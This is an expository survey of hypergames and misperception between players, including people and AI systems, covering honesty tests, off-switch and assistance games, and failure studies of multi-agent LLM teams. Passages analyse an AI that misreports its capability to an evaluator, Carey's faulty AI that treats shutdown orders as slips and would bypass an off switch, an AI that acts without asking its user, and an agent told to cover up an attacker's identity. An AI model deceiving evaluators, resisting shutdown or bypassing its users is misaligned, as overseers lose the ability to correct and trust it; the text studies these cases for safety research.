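A recent application is *Dynamic Hypergame for Task Assignment in Multi-platform Mobile Crowdsensing Under Incomplete Information* (2026). In crowdsensing, platforms pay people to collect data with their phones, such as noise levels or photographs. Several platforms compete for the same people, and none knows which people and tasks its rivals prefer, so each keeps a perception of those preferences and refines it each round. The paper reports a proof that the platforms reach a stable assignment, each in its own subjective game, when they know their own preferences and workers know how much effort each task takes. A learning algorithm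 handles the case where platforms and workers lack this knowledge, and in simulations it completed at least 41% more tasks than the alternatives. That gain can't all be credited to better perceptions of rivals, since the algorithm also learns how good each person's data are and how much effort tasks take.

### When play corrects an error

Play corrects optimism more reliably than pessimism. If someone thinks an action pays 10 when it really pays 0, she tries it and finds out. If she thinks it pays 0 when it really pays 10, she sticks with another action that pays 1 and has no reason to change. Errors that make people too cautious, like Row's, are therefore among the most likely to last.

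Even in the right situation, a player may not correct a wrong belief if it can't see what it is wrong about. The partners who stopped working saw the result of every project, but to correct their beliefs they would have needed to see each other's work or to consider that the projects were simply hard.

An opponent who exploits an error may reveal it. Bob had never thought of Scissors, but he learns of it the first time Ann plays it, so her advantage may not last beyond that round. Row's error makes both players worse off, so nobody exploits it in this way.

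Experimenting is also harder for Row and Column when they choose at the same time than when Row moves first. Row learns nothing new from a single round of cooperation, since Column has already decided to defect, though Column gets some evidence about Row. The experiment works only if Column takes Row's cooperation as a sign that Row isn't an exploiter, and then cooperates in a later round while Row is still cooperating. Until then, Row loses 1 each round, and a Row that is certain about Column will not start experimenting.

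## How can a person and an AI system that see different games be modelled?

A person and an AI system are usually in less similar positions than Row and Column, because the person often sets up the situation and the AI has to work out what it is. Suppose a developer tests whether an AI is honest about its capabilities, while the AI thinks the developer is checking for dangerous capabilities. Foxabbott and colleagues use this test as the main example for their model of players with different subjective games.

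### An honesty test that the AI misreads

The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI knows which it is and reports either "high" or "low". A human evaluator then decides whether to deploy the AI. The AI's payoff is 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. The AI and the evaluator see the evaluator's position differently.

| | Base game, which the evaluator sees | Game the AI sees |
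|---|---|---|
| **What she knows when she decides** | The report and the true capability | Only the report |
| **She gets 1 for deploying** | An AI that told the truth | An AI with low capability |
| **She gets −5 for deploying** | An AI that lied | An AI with high capability |
| **She gets 0 for** | Not deploying | Not deploying |

The game the AI sees has an equilibrium in which the AI always reports "low" and the evaluator deploys it whenever it does. She would know that the report was uninformative, but deploying would still give her an average payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, more than 0. The AI therefore expects to be deployed every time and to get a payoff of 1.

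In the base game, the evaluator deploys the AI only if its report is true. An AI that always says "low" is telling the truth 90% of the time, so its average payoff is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

It would have got 1 by telling the truth. The evaluator loses too, because she gets 0.9 on average instead of 1.

This outcome is a weak hypergame equilibrium, since each side plays its part in an equilibrium of its own game. It is not an equilibrium of either game, because in the base game the AI would gain by switching to honesty, and in the AI's game the evaluator cannot check the report.

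Both would do better if the evaluator told the AI what she was testing and that she already knew the answer, and the AI believed her. But she would then learn only that the AI is honest when it knows she can catch it lying. The payoffs in the example don't reflect this, because they depend on whether the AI's latest report was true, not on what it would say to someone who couldn't check.

### Diagrams inside diagrams

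Foxabbott and colleagues represent each side's game as an influence diagram. Circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when choosing, and an arrow into a circle or diamond shows what that event or payoff depends on. In the evaluator's diagram, an arrow runs from the AI's capability to her decision. The AI's diagram lacks this arrow because one of its mistakes is to believe that she decides without knowing its capability.

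Influence diagrams with several players normally assume that everyone agrees on the diagram. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption by working with a set of subjective models. Each model consists of a diagram and, for every player, a probability distribution over the models in the set. One model describes the actual situation, or the situation as the analyst sees it. Players must know their own beliefs, so every model a player considers possible must give her the beliefs she actually has.

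Two subjective models are enough for the honesty test:

- **S_E** contains the evaluator's diagram. The evaluator is certain of S_E, and the AI is certain of S_A.
- **S_A** contains the AI's diagram. Both are certain of S_A.

S_E is the actual situation. If we follow the beliefs from there, we get an infinite tree. The evaluator's branch repeats the whole tree, so she knows what the AI wrongly believes. The AI's branch contains only the AI's diagram at every level, so the AI thinks the evaluator sees the same game it does, thinks she believes the AI sees that game too, and so on.

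The AI never considers S_E possible, so a common prior could fit these beliefs only by giving the actual situation a probability of zero. The same was true of the two cooperative players who were each certain that the other was an exploiter.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their models can represent exactly the same situations as game trees in which players have no common prior. They convert diagrams into trees and trees into diagrams, matching the points at which a player has the same information and options. The conversion preserves the average payoff that each player expects from each strategy. The diagrams are more compact than the trees and show more clearly what the players disagree about. The proof also shows that a Nash equilibrium exists if there are finitely many models, each variable has finitely many values, and no player forgets anything.

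### Solving the test from the bottom up

However, in such an equilibrium, a player may expect irrational behaviour from someone it considers rational. Suppose the AI always reports "low". The evaluator deploys it only if the report is true, but her strategy must also specify what she would do in the game the AI imagines. She is certain that she is not in that game, so she expects to lose nothing if her strategy there is to toss a coin. The AI is certain that she is in that game, so it expects a coin toss whatever it reports, and "low" is as good as any other report. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, even though a rational evaluator in the game the AI imagines would always deploy it.

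A Bayesian equilibrium would avoid this problem because every type must best-respond, including the evaluator whom the AI imagines. But it applies to the stage before types are drawn, which the diagrams don't represent. Without a common prior, the players also have no agreed odds for that draw.

Foxabbott and colleagues instead cut the tree off at a finite depth and solve it from the bottom. At the lowest level, one player faces opponents whose behaviour is fixed, so finding that player's best choice is an ordinary decision problem. The analyst replaces the player's beliefs with this choice, which shortens the tree by one level, and repeats this until everyone in the actual game has a strategy. For the honesty test, they start by assuming that the AI thinks the evaluator expects an honest report.

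1. In the AI's game, an evaluator who trusts the report deploys the AI if it says "low" and not if it says "high".
2. The AI wants to be deployed, so it always says "low".
3. The actual evaluator expects this. She compares the report with the true capability and deploys the AI only if they match.

This gives the AI the same 0.8 as before, and now everyone expects the others to act sensibly given what they believe.

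The method's prediction can depend on the starting assumption, as in level-k reasoning. If the AI thought the evaluator expected a random report, it would expect her to ignore the report and always deploy, because that is worth 0.4 to her. Both reports would then be equally good for the AI, so the method would no longer predict a lie.

The bottom-up method can also make a different prediction from equilibrium in the AI's own game. If the probability of high capability were 0.3 instead of 0.1, an evaluator who knew that the AI always said "low" would expect 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 from deploying it and would refuse, so always saying "low" would no longer get the AI deployed in equilibrium. The method still predicts that the AI says "low", because the AI thinks the evaluator takes reports at face value. Which prediction is better depends on how much the AI thinks the evaluator knows about AIs that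 lie.

The method also assumes what Foxabbott and colleagues call open-mindedness: every situation in which a player might have to choose must be possible in some model that the player takes seriously. This excludes cases where the AI, before it reports, sees a file that its model of the test does not allow for, such as one showing that the evaluator already knows the AI's capability. The AI might discover its mistake in such a case, so the method is better at describing a misunderstanding than at describing how it ends. The test is hypothetical, and the paper does not examine how any real AI system interprets its tests.

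### An earlier network of diagrams

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014; first published in 2008) had already linked several diagrams to show what players believe about one another. Each diagram, called a "block", represents one way somebody might see the situation. For every decision in a block, an extra node gives each player's probabilities for which block the decision-maker is using.

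One example comes from baseball. The batting team's manager can send a runner to steal a base. The pitching team's manager can order a "pitch-out", which raises the chance of throwing out a stealing runner but hurts the pitching team if the runner stays put. The pitching manager thinks the runner is slow, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the batting manager believes the runner is fast. In the model, one block has a slow runner and the other a fast one. Sending a fast runner is always the better choice, so the pitching manager expects a steal with a probability of at least 80%.

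When the batting team is leading, a pitch-out is worth 26 to him on average if the slow runner tries to steal and −10 if he doesn't. Without a pitch-out, the values are 4 and 0. Since a batting manager who knows the runner is slow would not send him, ordering the pitch-out is worth

0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8,

compared with 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for not ordering it. (Gal and Pfeffer report that he does not order one, which doesn't follow from the payoffs they print.) In fact the batting manager knows that the runner is slow and keeps him where he is, so the pitch-out costs the pitching team 10 for nothing. The pitching manager is right about the runner and wrong only about what the other manager believes.

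Gal and Pfeffer explicitly set out to relax the common-prior assumption, and they offer this example as a case of conflicting beliefs, so Foxabbott and colleagues seem to overstate when they say that these networks assume a common prior. The two approaches differ more clearly in how they find a solution. Gal and Pfeffer join all the blocks into one large diagram and look for its Nash equilibrium. Each player then has to best-respond in every block, including blocks that exist only in a player's beliefs, so an imagined evaluator could not decide by coin toss when deploying was better.

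Their networks also allow for players who don't do what is best. For example, a baseball manager who thinks there is a 30% chance that he will give in to pressure and order a pitch-out on the next pitch can take this into account now. In Foxabbott and colleagues' solution, by contrast, players always best-respond to their beliefs.

Any Bayesian game can be rewritten as a network of about the same size, but rewriting a network as a Bayesian game can make it exponentially larger. Gal and Pfeffer also object that a type in a Bayesian game mixes two kinds of information. In poker, a player's type includes both the cards she holds and how often she thinks her opponent bluffs. In a network, the cards are a variable she observes, and her view of her opponent is a separate block.

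They tested the idea on rock-paper-scissors. Their program used a simple predictor of the opponent's next move and accounted for how the opponent might reason about that prediction. If the prediction was Rock, a naive opponent would play Rock. An opponent who expected the program to answer with Paper would play Scissors, and one who thought a step further would play Paper. The program estimated from recent play how likely each kind of opponent was and chose its best response.

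Gal and Pfeffer's program beat each of the ten top programs from an earlier competition over ten matches of 3,000 rounds. To test whether it could learn how the competition's winner reasoned, they disabled the winner's fallback to equilibrium play when losing, so the result overstates how well their program would do against the original winner. Even so, the program inferred how deeply its opponents reasoned and used this to its advantage. But all the programs were given the rules and designed to win, so none had to infer what game its opponents perceived.

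### AI systems that infer what a person wants

In the honesty test, the AI and the evaluator want different things, but in an assistance game, the AI tries to maximise the person's payoff and has to infer what that is. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws an early version of such a game as an influence diagram. The person knows the value of a hidden variable that determines how good each outcome is, while the AI sees only what the person does. The AI never sees the rewards, so even when the game is over, it may be unsure how well it did.

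The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this idea to give an AI a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose an AI is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to a person, who knows which it is. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the AI waits for her decision, she allows the action if it is worth 4 and otherwise switches the AI off. Waiting is therefore worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on average, so the AI does best to let her decide.

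This argument relies on the AI having an accurate picture of what it doesn't know. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when that picture is wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of assistance game.) In his example, an AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a bold one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which, and she tells the AI what to do. In one case out of ten, a programming error that the AI does not suspect has reversed a sign, so the AI thinks the bold option is worth either 2 or 54.

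A working AI follows her advice and earns 1.5 on average. A faulty AI always takes the bold option, which is worth an average of −24. Overall, the person can expect

0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−24) = −1.05,

so she would be better off without the AI. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI sees no reason to obey it. It allows for a chance of less than 1% that the person gives a random order by mistake. Since it thinks the bold option is better in every case, it has to interpret an order to play safe as one of these slips.

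A little doubt would be enough to change the faulty AI's decision. Suppose the person gives a random order 1% of the time, so she tells the AI to play safe by accident 0.5% of the time. Suppose also that the AI thinks there is a 1% chance of a reversed sign in its payoffs. Before it hears from her, it gives a probability of 0.5% to the case in which the sign is reversed and the bold option is worth −50. She would almost certainly tell it to play safe in that case, so when she gives that order, the AI considers a slip and a reversed sign about equally likely. The bold option is then worth roughly the average of −50 and 28, or −11, so the AI plays safe.

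But programmers would have to anticipate the error. Carey argues that an AI would need to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. The AI may not discover the mistake through experience either, because if it never sees the rewards, it cannot notice that it is getting −50 instead of the 54 it expected.

### Why an off switch is hard to protect

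Carey also considers an AI that must shut down when told to, whatever it thinks of the order. The person can then tell it to play safe, and can switch it off if it starts on the bold option. A working AI gives her a payoff of 1 and a faulty one gives her 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can reach the bold option in a way that nobody can interrupt by switching it off, it will do so.

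Rewarding the AI for shutting down causes other problems. If the reward is large, a working AI shuts down too, and the person gets nothing. If the reward only makes up for what the AI would otherwise have earned, a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as finding another use for its parts, is enough to make the AI avoid it. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can check separately and that still works when much of the rest of the system is wrong. The AI must also have no incentive to remove the module.

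Another possible safeguard is testing the AI's model of the person before relying on it. Milli and colleagues proposed that an AI should follow orders for a while, check how well it can predict them, and keep following orders if it predicts badly. Carey's counterexample is an AI that cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. The person always chooses the good one, but the AI records both as the same action, so it seems to predict her perfectly. Once it acts on its own, it always carries out the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the AI will never shut down when told to. In a hypergame, this would be a mistake about the available actions, and nobody could detect it from the AI's record of predictions.

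An AI can also misread a person because it is wrong about how she makes decisions. The language models that Liu and colleagues tested, for instance, assumed that people choose more rationally than they do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines how much such errors matter when an AI infers from a person's choices what she wants. In the worst case, a nearly correct model of the person can still lead to an arbitrarily large error about what she wants. But under assumptions the paper calls mild, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Whether a slightly wrong model is safe therefore depends on whether real people meet those assumptions.

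### When the person is wrong about the machine

The person can be the one who is mistaken. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example in which a robot can press one of two switches. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the robot's supervisor believes the reverse. She writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the robot does, and the robot maximises that number. Because she rewards pressing the switch she thinks is safe, the robot ends up in the unsafe state.

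The robot has understood her reward function perfectly, and she has described exactly what she wants in the world as she sees it. A reward function that made the robot press the other switch would look wrong to her. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single reward function that gives the right behaviour in both the person's model and the robot's. If so, an AI that searches for her one "true" reward function will not find one.

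The example depends on the supervisor being able to reward only the pressing of a switch. She is limited in this way because, in the formal model, rewards attach to actions and the robot can't act once it has reached an end state. If she could reward the robot for arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would work in both models. She would expect the robot to press one switch, and it would press the other but still end up where she wanted it.

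Mechergui and Sreedharan's solution has a similar aim. They describe what the person expects as a set of conditions on how often the robot visits certain states, such as "never" for a state it must avoid. A reward function satisfies her if everything the robot might do, according to her model of it, meets those conditions. It is misspecified if some optimal behaviour for the actual robot breaks one of them. The robot should therefore use the reward function as evidence about her expectations, and then either meet them in the real world or recognise that it can't. Their algorithm infers what she might expect and asks her questions to find out.

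Asking the supervisor to list her expectations at the start may not be enough, because she may leave out states that she thinks are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. If the robot asks about the table, a supervisor who had dismissed the idea can say at once that she doesn't want it there, but one who had never thought of it has to form a view first.

### When each knows something the other does not

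A person and an AI can also have different information without either being wrong about the game. In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) remove that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that an AI may then do best to bypass the person, even if the person is perfectly rational and the two share the same goals.

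In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what they both get if the code runs. If it doesn't, they get 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
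|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. She expects an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she says no, and 2 on version 2.0, so she says yes. Their average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI asks only when it has code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking. The user still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

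If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make the right choice every time. The average would then be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI could always leave the decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always do this when it can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the person more information, giving the AI less, or letting them exchange limited messages can make the AI defer less often when both act optimally. These results assume that asking does not itself lower the payoff and that the two interact only once.

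The structure of the game is common knowledge, so nobody has misperceived anything. A small change brings back the kind of mistake the AI made in the honesty test. Suppose the user can see which code the AI has, but the AI doesn't know this. It then runs the code for version 1.0 without asking, and they get 1.75 instead of the 2 they would have got if it had always asked. If the AI makes the opposite mistake and thinks she can see the code when she can't, it always asks and they get only 1. In this example, overestimating what the user knows lowers their payoff more than underestimating it, but leaves her in control of every decision.

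## What goes wrong when AI agents misjudge one another?

AI agents can misjudge each other, just as they can misjudge what a user knows, often with no person watching closely enough to notice. Developers now split many jobs among several LLM agents, for example one that plans, one that writes code and one that tests it. When such a team fails, the cause may be an agent's wrong belief about a partner, a bad instruction or a simple mistake, and published counts of failures tend not to separate these causes.

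### Failures in teams of language models

Much of the later work builds on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,642 traces (records of what a team of agents wrote and did) from seven frameworks, the software that gives agents their roles and passes messages between them. Human experts studied a small part of the collection to identify the kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the rest.

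About 44% of the failures concerned system design, such as agents that ignored the task's requirements or repeated steps for no reason. Another 24% concerned checking the result. The remaining 32.3% fall into a six-part category called inter-agent misalignment, which accounted for 36.9% of failures in a smaller set of 210 traces.

| Failure | What happens | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something that does not follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
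| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| No request for clarification | An agent guesses when it should have asked | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | The exchange starts over and loses what came before | 2.2% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another one told it | 1.9% |
| Information withholding | An agent keeps back something another one needs | 0.85% |

This category is broader than agent-agent misalignment as used so far, which means that two agents have different subjective games. It also includes agents that reason well but then act against their own reasoning, which doesn't involve misjudging another agent. The failures that most directly involve another agent's knowledge are failing to ask questions, ignoring input and withholding information, which together make up just under 10% of all failures. Cemri and colleagues nevertheless suspect a common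 weakness in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, because the failures occur even when the agents can write to each other in plain language.

### Mistaken about a partner, or just mistaken?

To find out how many of these traces really show one agent misjudging another, Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, went back to Cemri and colleagues' data. They kept a trace only if it met four conditions:

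- a partner had an identifiable role, belief, intention or piece of knowledge,
- another agent acted without taking it into account,
- the trace showed what the better action would have been, and
- someone could write a clear question and answer about the case.

Of the 242 traces they coded, all already labelled as inter-agent misalignment, only 39 (16%) clearly met all four criteria. They had excluded another 258 traces in which the "partner" was a program that only ran code for solving maths problems, so it had no beliefs to misjudge.

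The figure of 39 may be too low, because a real misjudgment is left out if the trace doesn't show what the agent should have done. The share also varies widely with the model. In the MetaGPT framework, 28 of 53 traces qualified when the agents ran on GPT-4o, but only 4 of 47 did with Claude and none of 86 with CodeLlama. Two coders agreed on 17 of 18 traces in a trial, although eight of those were easy cases with a partner that runs code.

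Some of the clear cases are also open to doubt. In one, the agent in charge of Spotify asked for an access token, and a supervisor agent gave it account passwords instead. The supervisor was wrong about what its partner needed, but it may simply have misread the conversation.

One way to separate the causes is to ask what the agent would have done if it had known the truth about its partner. If it would have acted well, the problem was a misperception. If it knew the truth and still acted badly, it lacked skill. If it acted badly because its instructions said so, whoever wrote them is at fault. *Global Coherence* (2026) similarly distinguishes a team that lacks information from one whose models are too weak. In its experiments, supplying the missing information removed the predicted failures, but changing how the models reasoned did not.

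A failure often has no single cause, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for a single failure. For example, a project might fail because the planner left out a detail, the coder didn't ask about it and the tester didn't check for it. Correcting any one of these mistakes might have saved the project.

### Agents that work for different people

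Most of Cemri and colleagues' teams ran on models from 2024 or earlier, and all the agents in a team worked for the same user. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent represented a different person or organisation and had private files, tools and instructions. It could look up the other agents in a directory and message them.

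Several of the failures are misperceptions. One agent, preparing an antitrust document, reported that an expert's report was "not provided", but it had never contacted the agent that had it. In other runs, agents asked their partners to analyse files that the partners did not have. Some partners pointed this out, while others guessed at an answer.

An agent can also be wrong about itself and pass the error on. One agent's usual browser tool was off, so it told the others that it had no web access, although it could have fetched web pages by running a short script. Everyone believed this and nobody tried again. In the terms used earlier, the base game contained an action that disappeared from every player's subjective game, even that of the agent who could have taken it.

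Errors like this spread because agents don't check one another's claims. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took statements about files and access on trust. This mostly lets honest mistakes through when agents share a goal, but it also lets lies through when they are rivals.

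Other failures in the same runs did not involve misjudging anyone. A shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait contradicted a warehouse list showing the item in stock, but it gave up on the purchase anyway. In a security exercise, an agent received proof of which computer an attacker had used and still named a decoy, because it had private instructions to cover up the truth.

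Even the silent antitrust agent is hard to classify. Agents contacted one another mainly when they learned from the task description that someone else had a missing document. The silent agent may have dismissed the option of asking because it believed that nobody had the report, or it may have been unaware of the option because its prompt contained nothing about who might have it. Message records usually don't show which happened.

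Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automatic labelling, and they claim only to show which failures occur, not how often. There is no newer figure to compare with the 32.3%. Their results suggest that agents can appear to succeed while understanding each other poorly. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements left both sides with less than they could jointly have had, even though they had filed matching contracts.

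### Keeping track of another agent's beliefs

Long before LLM agents, researchers had worked out how an ideal agent should reason about a partner it does not fully understand. The best-known model is the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005 in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes one agent acting over time in a world it cannot fully observe. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities after every observation. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to models of the other agent, each covering what that agent believes, what it wants and how it chooses.

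Suppose two delivery robots, Red and Blue, are heading for a bridge that is equally likely to be open or blocked. Red thinks there is a 50% chance that Blue has received a reliable traffic report. If Blue has no report, it is equally likely to go on or turn back. Red then sees Blue turn back.

| The bridge is | Blue | Red's belief before | Chance that Blue turns back | Red's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
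| Blocked | Knows it is blocked | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Open | Knows it is open | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked | Has no report | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Open | Has no report | 25% | 50% | 25% |

We get the last column by multiplying each starting belief by the chance that Blue turns back, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Red now thinks there is a 75% chance that the bridge is blocked. If Red then sees cars crossing, only the last row remains possible, and Red learns both that the bridge is open and that Blue was guessing.

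If Red had been sure from the start that Blue had a report, that mistake would have made Red wrongly certain that the bridge was blocked, and Red would have turned back too.

In general, the world changes and the other agent learns things as well, so the update needs more steps. Let b(s, m) be the probability agent i gives to the world being in state s and the other agent, j, having model m. After i takes action a_i and observes o_i, its new belief is

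b′(s′, m′) = c Σ_{s,m} b(s, m) Σ_{a_j} P(a_j | m) T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) O_i(o_i | s′, a_i, a_j) Σ_{o_j} O_j(o_j | s′, a_i, a_j) D(m′ | m, a_j, o_j).

For every state and model it considers possible, agent i

1. uses the model to predict what j did, which gives P(a_j | m),
2. works out how the two actions would have changed the world, which gives T,
3. asks how likely its own observation would then have been, which gives O_i, and
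4. considers what j might have observed, which gives O_j, and how j would have changed its mind as a result. D is 1 if j's model would have changed from m to m′, and 0 otherwise.

The number c makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Agent i then chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff given these beliefs.

Since j may be reasoning about i in the same way, the models could nest forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit their depth. An agent at depth 0 has beliefs only about the world and treats the other agent as part of it. An agent at depth 1 has beliefs about the world and about depth-0 agents, and so on. The agents don't need to have a common prior or be in equilibrium. Each does what is best given its own view, so the model suits players who see different games.

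This reasoning takes a lot of computation. An agent that considers M models at every level and reasons to depth l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and a depth of three, that is about 1,000 POMDPs, and even one can be very hard to solve when the agent has to plan many steps ahead. The number of models also grows over time. If Blue might see either of two things at each step, a single starting model has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions after ten steps, one for each sequence Blue might have seen. Practical programs therefore track a small sample of models or stop at a low depth.

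When agents' models of each other are cut off at some depth, each agent assumes its partner reasons less deeply than it does, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. Two agents that reason equally deeply are therefore always wrong about each other, and more computing power would not fix this.

### When two agents reason to the same depth

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mistake matters using LLM agents with a fixed theory-of-mind order, which works like a level in the level-k model. An order-0 agent does not reason about its partner's thinking, and every other agent is sure that its partner is exactly one order below it.

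In their simplest game, two agents choose A or B at the same time without communicating. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Each sees only what the other chose in the previous round. Suppose both have just chosen A.

| Order | What it expects its partner to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose A again | Switches to B |
| 1 | Switch to B | Stays with A |
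| 2 | Stay with A | Switches to B |

An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent succeed immediately, because the first switches and the second stays. If the order-0 agent reasons one step deeper, each expects the other to switch, so both stay with A and fail. They face the same choice in the next round, reason the same way and fail again. People who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side have a similar problem, though they usually sort it out.

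Both agents know the rules and the payoffs, and each would choose correctly if it were right about the other. They misperceive only how the partner thinks. Deeper reasoning is not always harmful, since raising one of two order-1 agents to order 2 restores coordination. Coordination depends on whether one agent's order is exactly one above the other's, which Mu and colleagues call alignment.

They ran every pairing 30 times, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Besides the choice between A and B, which the agents faced 15 times in a row, there were three tasks in which the agents moved around:

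- In two grid tasks, each agent had to reach its own target without bumping into the other. The second grid was so narrow that one agent had to step away from its target to let the other pass.
- In a task based on the video game Overcooked, the agents shared a small kitchen and had to cook and deliver an onion soup.

The table shows the range of averages across pairings. A failed attempt at one of the three movement tasks counts as the maximum number of steps.

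| Pair | A or B (points out of 75) | First grid (steps, at most 30) | Second grid (steps, at most 30) | Overcooked (steps, at most 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders one apart | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–51.0 |
| Orders equal or two apart | 0 | 23.4–30 | 29.9–30 | 83.5–100 |

When the agents could see how often their partner had chosen each option so far, instead of only its last choice, some of the mismatched pairs occasionally succeeded. Their averages were only 0 to 22 points, compared with 75 for the matched pairs.

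### An agent that estimates its partner's order

Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that works out its partner's order as they interact. It predicts what partners of orders 0, 1 and 2 would each do next, responds to one of these predictions, and then checks all three against what the partner did.

They tried two ways of picking an imagined partner. Follow-the-Leader uses whichever one has made the fewest wrong predictions. Hedge picks at random, with better predictors more likely to be chosen because each wrong prediction multiplies an imagined partner's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If orders 0 and 2 have each been wrong once and order 1 never has, Hedge uses the order-1 prediction 58% of the time and the others 21% each.

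In Overcooked, for example, neither agent is in the other's way for the first few steps, so the adaptive agent learns nothing about its partner. At step 5, both want to reach the pot. An order-0 partner tries to take the same spot, while an order-1 partner waits. The adaptive agent sees which happens, then gives way to an order-0 partner or goes ahead of an order-1 partner.

| Pair | A or B | First grid | Second grid | Overcooked |
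|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-Leader with a fixed-order partner | 70–75 | 5.9–7.8 | 7.0–10.5 | 43.5–52.2 |
| Two Follow-the-Leader agents | 0 | 20.9 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Hedge with a fixed-order partner | 70–73 | 6.0–8.2 | 8.1–10.1 | 46.0–57.6 |
| Two Hedge agents | 68 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

With a fixed-order partner, both Follow-the-Leader and Hedge agents do almost as well as an agent that had the right order from the start. But two Follow-the-Leader agents never coordinate in the game with A and B. Both start by assuming that the other is order 0, so both stay. Both then see that they were wrong, assume order 1, and switch together. This pattern continues because both keep adjusting in the same way. Hedge avoids this because its random picks eventually make the two agents act differently.

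That suggests a much simpler solution to this game. Each agent could repeat its choice after a success and toss a coin after a failure. Each toss has an even chance of ending the deadlock, so the agents would fail about once on average and score about 70 points, slightly more than two Hedge agents do. Two identical agents need something to tell them apart, and theory of mind is only one way to provide it. With an agreed rule such as "the agent with the lower serial number switches", they would score all 75.

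Reasoning about the partner may be more useful in a task like Overcooked, where the right move changes constantly. When Mu and colleagues paired many kinds of agents there, the Follow-the-Leader version needed 48.1 steps on average and the best fixed order, order 1, needed 56.0. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning, without any explicit theory of mind, needed 49.1.

The effect also shrank when Mu and colleagues repeated the first game with three options, which gave the agents more ways to succeed, and with a setting that made the model's choices more random. Mismatched pairs then scored 41 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74, so the ranges overlap. Because both the number of options and the setting changed at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show how often such mismatches arise in practice, since Mu and colleagues imposed the orders on their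 agents.

### Language models built on hypergames

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, who wrote the survey of hypergames discussed earlier, have also used hypergames in LLM agents. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025), a program pairs up the players and checks their moves. Each player chooses its move using a language model and a formal hierarchy of beliefs about its opponent. The players played the two-person version of the guessing game once. The LLM players could come closer than a standard economic model both to human guesses and to the best answer.

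Zero is the best guess when only two play this game, but few people choose it, so an agent that imitates people well will usually play badly.

A second paper by the same three researchers, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025), tests whether the extra structure helps. It compares a simple game-theoretic model, a language model alone, and a language model placed inside a more traditional agent design. The comparison covers 25 configurations and over 2,000 reasoning samples, and includes disguised versions of the game that a model is less likely to recognise from its training. Structure inspired by human thinking could make the agents more like people, but adding more of it did not reliably increase the resemblance, and the results depended heavily on the underlying model.

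A guessing game uses little of what hypergames can model, because no player overlooks an option, as Bob overlooked Scissors, or misreads a partner's payoffs, as Row did. A teammate also needs to predict what one particular partner will do, which is a different skill from matching people's guesses.

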